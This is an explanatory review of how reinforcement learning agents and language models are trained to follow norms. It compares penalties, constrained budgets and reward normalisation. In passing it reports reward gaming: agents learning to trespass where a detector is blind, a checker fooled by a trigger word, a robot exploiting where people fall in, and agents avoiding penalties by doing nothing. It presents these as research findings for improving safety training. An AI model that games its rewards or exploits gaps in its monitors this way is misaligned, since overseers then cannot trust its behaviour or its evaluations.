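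Alcaraz built six small, predictable environments, one for each possible combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent itself defeats the norm, whether a compliant route exists, and whether pursuing a second goal also defeats the norm. The other two combinations can't occur. When two paths scored equally under a remedy, Alcaraz recorded the worse one.

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
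|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only road | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent takes too little from a shared energy pool so that it may buy from the national grid | Take the right amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It takes too little because it shares with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
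| A tram can make itself late | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tram can serve a busy stop by waiting | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "reward only" agent ignores norms, and in three of the six situations it breaks the rule. The comparison doesn't include a fairer baseline, an agent that puts avoiding violations first and reward second, as many norm-following agents do. Lex-O's advantage over Lex-C also depends on one moral judgement, that a generous agent may profit from the exception its generosity creates. Alcaraz suggests Lex-C for designers who disagree.

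Unlike Lex, the other two require someone to specify which states count as goals. None of the remedies covers two agents that create exceptions for each other. Alcaraz concludes that no existing method is guaranteed to prevent norm avoidance.

### When the labels are wrong

Both approaches also depend on the program that labels what is happening. If it mistakes a garden for a road, both kinds of agent learn from the wrong number. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning reward machines (automata that output rewards) assume perfect labels, which real sensors and AI detectors rarely provide.

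Suppose a violation costs 40 points but the detector catches only half of all violations. The average cost of a violation is then 20, so the penalty deters like a penalty of 20 with perfect detection. If the detector also raises a false alarm on one lawful step in ten, a lawful step costs 4 points on average, and breaking the norm costs only 16 more than obeying it. With a hit rate $h$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a penalty $p$, the difference is

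$$(h - f)\,p$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the same factor in a survey of programs that score language models' answers. Those programs give each answer one verdict, and training compares answers with one another, so the average effect of false alarms cancels out. A norm detector, however, runs at every step, so a longer route collects more false alarms.

This matters for the earlier courier whose lawful route takes 10 steps and whose shortcut takes 5. If no alarms go off while the courier stays at home, these penalties make the lawful route the best choice:

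| Trespasses detected | False alarms on lawful steps | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | Above 29.9 |
| Half | None | Above 59.7 |
| All | One in ten | Between 47.3 and 59.5 |
| Half | One in ten | None |

In the last row, the courier trespasses if the penalty is below about 85 and stays at home if it is higher. A strict ranking works better when violations are missed, because an average of −0.5 still ranks below 0. But it works worse when there are false alarms, because any journey then scores below staying at home.

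These calculations assume random errors. If a camera never covers one corner of the garden, the courier can learn to trespass there, and no penalty will stop it. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors an agent can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one study they cite, a language model trained with the scores flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

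Parac and colleagues handle uncertain labels by keeping a probability for each state of the automaton. With noisy labels, their agents did about as well as agents given hand-built reward machines. However, they tested the method on tasks such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office, not on norms. The method also can't detect a trespass that no sensor registers.

### Does a penalty turn a duty into a price?

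Even with perfect labels and no loopholes, a penalised agent will break a norm whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Critics object that this treats a duty as something an agent may ignore for a large enough reward. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues that rewards settle moral conflicts through an "optimization calculus", in which the reward values determine which duty the agent sets aside and nobody controls the choice directly. Alcaraz likewise notes that some methods can't guarantee respect for moral principles when breaking them brings a much larger reward.

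Calculated weights answer part of this objection, but only in the environment for which the designer calculated them. If the norms rank strictly above the task, no amount of task reward can make up for a violation, but the car may then stay in the garage to avoid breaking any rules.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that neither rules nor a single reward is a sufficient basis for ethics. Like Abel and colleagues, they object that rules written in advance work badly in new situations, and they add that obeying rules builds no lasting habits. They also argue that a single reward hides the trade-offs between values and is open to gaming. They would rather train virtues, meaning stable dispositions such as honesty, and test whether these persist when a researcher changes the agent's incentives or partners.

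Their roadmap has agents learn from imperfect examples of good conduct, keep values as separate objectives and draw on more ethical traditions, including Confucian and Daoist ones. It also includes an existing technique that pulls the agent towards a model of virtuous behaviour. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $L$ is the average squared difference between its action probabilities and those of the model, and $\lambda$ is a weight. This brings the price back. Suppose a courier gains 10 points by trespassing, the model never trespasses, and the courier trespasses with probability $x$. With two possible actions, $L = x^2$, so the courier maximises $10x - \lambda x^2$ and trespasses with probability $5/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 50$ it trespasses on one trip in ten, and no finite $\lambda$ brings that to zero.

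Ghasemi and Crowley report no experiments of their own, and they ask whether any such method can avoid reducing ethics to one number in the end. They keep explicit rules for the most serious matters. In their proposed design, a "deontic guard" blocks forbidden actions before the agent chooses between a virtuous policy and one that pursues the best outcome.

### Acting on reasons

Dargasz's alternative is an agent that works out its duties from reasons. In the example, a robot delivering a package crosses a bridge where it might push people into the water, and sometimes somebody falls in. One rule links "a person is drowning" to a duty to rescue, and another links "a person is on the bridge" to a duty not to push. A ranking settles conflicts. The robot learns the rules and the ranking from a "moral judge", who tells it after a mistake which reason it overlooked. One neural network then carries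 out the delivery, another carries out the rescue, and a third blocks moves that would push somebody.

Dargasz compared this robot with one trained on a weighted sum, using the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to find the weight. (The calculation gave 3.56, though the training used 3.45.) Each robot played 1,000 episodes:

| | Reason-based | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
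| Episodes in which somebody needed rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based robot pushed people only when its two duties conflicted, because the judge had taught it to put rescue first. The other robot had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and it waited there before delivering its package. The reason-based robot often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before anybody fell in.

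An agent that ignores probabilities can do harm. In a harder test, every episode began with one person in the water and another in the robot's way. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the second person in, and the first had a 30% chance of drowning at each step. The reason-based robot pushed someone into the water in 450 of 1,000 episodes and completed only 413 rescues. Dargasz defends the robot's reasoning because the judge didn't know these probabilities, but concedes that the results may make people resent the ranking.

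Rewards also still matter one level down, where the networks learn from them. The network had learned only not to push anyone, but the judge considered stepping onto an occupied bridge a breach of duty. The robot could therefore state the right duty and still carry it out in a way the judge rejected.

### What stated rules offer in reply

The best defence of explicit norms is that people can inspect, audit and contest them. Scheutz and Little argue in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, even when the norms conflict. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't, because it never forms general principles from its rewards.

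That criticism also applies to a penalised agent's Q-table, but the restraining bolt, which is separate from the table, contains the norm as a formula. It can also log every violation, whatever the penalty. The agent treats a 40-point penalty just like a 40-point toll, but the people responsible for it can see from the log that it broke a rule, and can demand an explanation or a change. A resident whose garden the courier crosses can read the rule and argue that its exception is too broad. If the agent learned a disposition from examples instead, there may be no written rule to dispute. Dargasz's proposal keeps this advantage because its reasons are also explicit rules.

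An audit that counts only violations would still find none by the waiting tram. The log also needs to record how often each exception applied and what the agent did just beforehand.

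## Does the same choice arise when language models are trained?

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning face much the same choice between penalties and separate objectives. The state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the model is the policy. The reward usually comes once, at the end of a reply. A program may compute it, for instance by checking the answer to a maths problem, or a second model may estimate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the second model is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of replies. When a language model works as an agent, its episodes also include actions such as running a command or phoning a customer.

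A developer training a language model can subtract a fixed penalty for each harmful reply or forbidden action, or set a limit on these and let the training program adjust the penalty. The developer can also score each norm separately and combine the scores later. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) combines them while the model is generating text, which sets the trade-off between reward and harm without changing the trained model.

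### Separate scores for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with a limit on harm. Crowdworkers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, then ranked replies to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. Separating the two questions increased agreement among the crowdworkers, from 61.7% for one overall preference to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety.

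Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A harmful reply should have a positive cost and a harmless one a negative cost. They couldn't guarantee that no reply would have a positive cost, so they limited the average cost and let a Lagrange multiplier set the penalty. As with any limit on an average, many harmless replies can offset a very harmful one.

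After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop was not all due to the multiplier, because each round also added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful replies.

To test the adjusted multiplier, they also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's replies with those of the original model. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted multiplier. They tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

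Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, made a closer comparison. Han trained a small model that reads both text and images to decline harmful requests, while another model estimated how likely each reply was to be harmful. With a budget of 10% harm, the multiplier rose to 2 during training and then settled at 1.42. Han repeated the training with each of those numbers as a fixed penalty and tested the models on new prompts:

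| Penalty for harm | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2% |
| Adjusted to meet the budget | 7.6% |
| Fixed at 2 | 8.1% |
| Fixed at 1.42 | 12.0% |

A fixed penalty of 2 did about as well as the budget, but Han knew to try 2 only because the budget run had reached it. The weight the multiplier settled at was almost useless on its own. These results come from single runs. When Han repeated the budget run with two more seeds, harm fell by 5.7 points with one and only 0.2 with the other.

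Fixed weights become harder to choose when there are several norms. *CAPO* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, reports that retuning the weights often replaces one violation with another.

### When the order of adding matters

A popular algorithm for training language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), breaks the equivalence between fixed penalties and a weighted sum of separate objectives. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies. The program scores them and computes an "advantage" for each reply $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

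$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards in the group are. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose one reply completes a task by breaking a rule and earns $1 - p$ points, where $p$ is the penalty. The only other reply keeps the rule, fails the task and earns 0. With a penalty of 0.9, the rule-breaking reply earns 0.1 points and its advantage is 0.71. Its advantage is −0.71 whether the penalty is 1.1 or 100. The size of the penalty determines which reply the training favours, but not how strongly.

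Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can make an adjusted penalty useless. On harmful prompts, Han's reward was $1 - (1+\lambda)h$, where $h$ is the estimated probability of harm and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The division cancels $1+\lambda$. In three runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet 10.2% of replies were harmful, compared with 8.9% without a budget.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward separately before adding them. In the example, the rule-breaker's advantage becomes $0.71 - 0.71w$, so a larger weight $w$ now discourages rule-breaking more strongly. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

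They argue that summing the rewards before normalising them loses information, and *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that replies with the same weighted total then get the same advantage, however they earned it. But a designer whose goal is to maximise the weighted total has no reason to tell such replies apart. Liu and colleagues also give the example of three replies that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and say that separate normalisation distinguishes them. With equal weights it doesn't, because each reply's two normalised scores cancel to zero.

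With separate normalisation, a weight also no longer equals a fixed penalty. In a group of 16 replies, the normalised gap between breaking and keeping a norm is about 2 if half the replies break it and about 4 if only one does, so the same violation is penalised about twice as heavily when it is rare.

The program could instead subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the original weighted sum. This worked for Han once the harm estimates were accurate, though separate normalisation worked better. But in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, the model trained without the division never learned the required format.

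Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared both orders of adding, with fixed and adjusted weights, on a model that plans a car's path. The rules were to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for any scene with a serious violation. The figures are for real traffic scenes:

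| Weights | Normalisation | Stayed on drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| Fixed, equal | After adding | 62.5% | 0.445 |
| Fixed, equal | Before adding | 66.1% | 0.490 |
| Fixed, chosen from earlier behaviour | After adding | 64.3% | 0.463 |
| Fixed, chosen from earlier behaviour | Before adding | 76.5% | 0.623 |
| Adjusted | After adding | 88.7% | 0.743 |
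| Adjusted | Before adding | 92.8% | 0.774 |

Normalising before adding helped in every pair, but adjusting the weights helped more. Even the best version missed its target of 99% compliance with the drivable-area rule. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights and, unlike Han, didn't test weights taken from a successful adjusted run. The older algorithm PPO, also with adjusted weights, scored 0.737 on these scenes and beat their method on synthetic ones by 0.536 to 0.516.

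### Paying one reward only when another is met

Weights can also fail to prioritise one objective if the other is much easier. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to be brief but gave fewer correct answers, and halving the weight on brevity made little difference. They then gave the brevity reward only for correct answers. On a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong replies rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

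A developer could use the same kind of gate for norms by giving the task reward only for compliant behaviour. Girgis and colleagues tried this by training on the overall driving score. The result was 0.612, worse than before training. They explain that any serious violation reduces the reward to zero, so a car that fixes one fault but still has another gets no reward for the improvement.

### Penalising the path and rewarding the outcome

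An agent can also reach a good outcome in a forbidden way, for example by settling a billing dispute with a phone call outside business hours. *RLVP*, a study from July 2026, adds a second score for the path the agent takes to the outcome. Much like a restraining bolt, a program checks each action against fixed rules. The program subtracts points from the tokens of a forbidden action and adds points to those of a required one. Training normalises the outcome and path scores separately before combining them.

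The agent can also learn from the path score when it can't learn from the outcome score. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the outcome advantages are zero, but a penalty still separates the attempts that broke a rule from those that didn't.

The main tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters as agents in simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required agents to check preconditions before acting, not to repeat a request that had just been refused, and to read a file before changing it. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full method kept a high success rate, and nearly all their episodes were free of violations.

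In TerminalBench, a benchmark where agents run real shell commands, the path score cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode over five seeds. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 9.7% of tasks with it and 12.2% without it, a difference within the noise. With so few successes, the test can't show whether a more capable agent would perform worse if it followed the rules.

*RLVP* gives four rules for designing penalties:

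1. Penalise specific bad actions, not a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by doing nothing.
2. Keep a reward for the outcome.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the required action.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the required action during training and that a program can check it.

The evidence for keeping an outcome reward comes from a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote mathematical proofs. It lost points for each step the proof checker rejected and got no reward for finishing. Its success rate fell to about zero on all three seeds because it could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Adding a credit to the penalty fixed this on only one of the three seeds. The penalty was for mistakes, not for breaking a norm, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often norms would cause it.

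Unsuitable rules can cause the same collapse. In a simulation of airline customer service, generic rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making the calls it needed. Rules based on the airline's own procedures avoided this, but the agent still did no better on the task than one trained only on outcomes.

Another test illustrates the fourth rule. Before changing a protected file, the agent had to read an access file and request permission. It never tried this during training, so it never earned credit for it, and every method that relied only on rewards ended with a success rate of zero. One demonstration was enough to teach it to the agent.

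Where the program attaches the penalty may also matter. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) assign each reward mainly to the parts of a reply relevant to what its checker tests. They report faster learning and better results on three kinds of task.

### Norms that a program can't check

A program can check directly whether an agent read a file before changing it, but a rule like "do not help with harmful requests" requires another model to judge each reply. Dai and colleagues' final cost model labelled safety correctly in 85.8% of test cases and agreed with people's rankings in 70.4%.

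Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that this kind of cost model reacts to keywords. For example, the model marked a refusal as unsafe even though it called an attack on government databases "dangerous and unethical". They also blamed the training data. Five replies to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the comparisons can push a safe reply's score into the unsafe range just because another reply was safer.

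They trained a classifier on safety labels alone and returned to a fixed penalty $\lambda$, which applies only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds a limit $d$:

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\left(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ when the penalty $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, that means a penalty of at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards that can also be negative, but the penalty may then need to be twice as large. They used a moderate penalty, and human evaluators preferred their model's replies in about 60% of comparisons. The bound applies to the average cost under the best policy, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular reply is safe or that training finds that policy.

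A judge that ranks replies well can still misestimate the rate that a budget limits. One of Han's judges estimated that the model refused 18% of harmless requests, when it actually refused 2%. Because the budget for such refusals was 10%, the program kept raising the penalty for refusing, which also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Han corrected the estimates with a few hundred labelled replies. Over three seeds, with separate normalisation, harm fell from 7.6% without the correction to 4.8% with it.

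Letting the agent judge itself worked poorly in *RLVP*. In a customer-service task, a model that penalised its own violations caught all of them, and only about 6% of its flags were false, but training on its judgements gave zero task success. A fixed program that applied the same penalties averaged 33%. *RLVP* calls the program's advantage decisive on every seed, but the standard deviation of 47 points means the success came mostly or entirely from one seed in three.

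The guarantees from small worlds don't extend to language models either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the convex hull and use it to find sufficient weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and develops a method that aims to meet it with high probability.

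RLHF also usually penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. With that term, if the original model sometimes breaks the norm, the optimal model still sometimes breaks it under any finite norm penalty. If breaking the norm doesn't change the task reward, a norm penalty $p$ multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{-p/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on staying close to the original. For a model that starts with violations in 10% of replies and $\beta = 0.5$, a penalty of 1 reduces them to 1.5% and a penalty of 2 to 0.2%. At Han's setting of $\beta = 0.02$, the predicted violation rate is negligible, so most of the remaining harm must have other causes.

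Some researchers train language models on norms in games, where a violation is again an exact event. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) does this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example by penalising a model for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. In *Pedagogical Games*, a model trained only on numerical games, with no moral text, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated environments. This happened only when the training games involved a group sharing a common good, rather than two players, and their complexity suited the model's ability.

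*MoralReason* (2025) uses written dilemmas instead and rewards a model for decisions that fit a chosen moral theory. Training on utilitarianism or deontology clearly shifted the model's choices towards that theory on new kinds of dilemma, but virtue ethics was harder to train.
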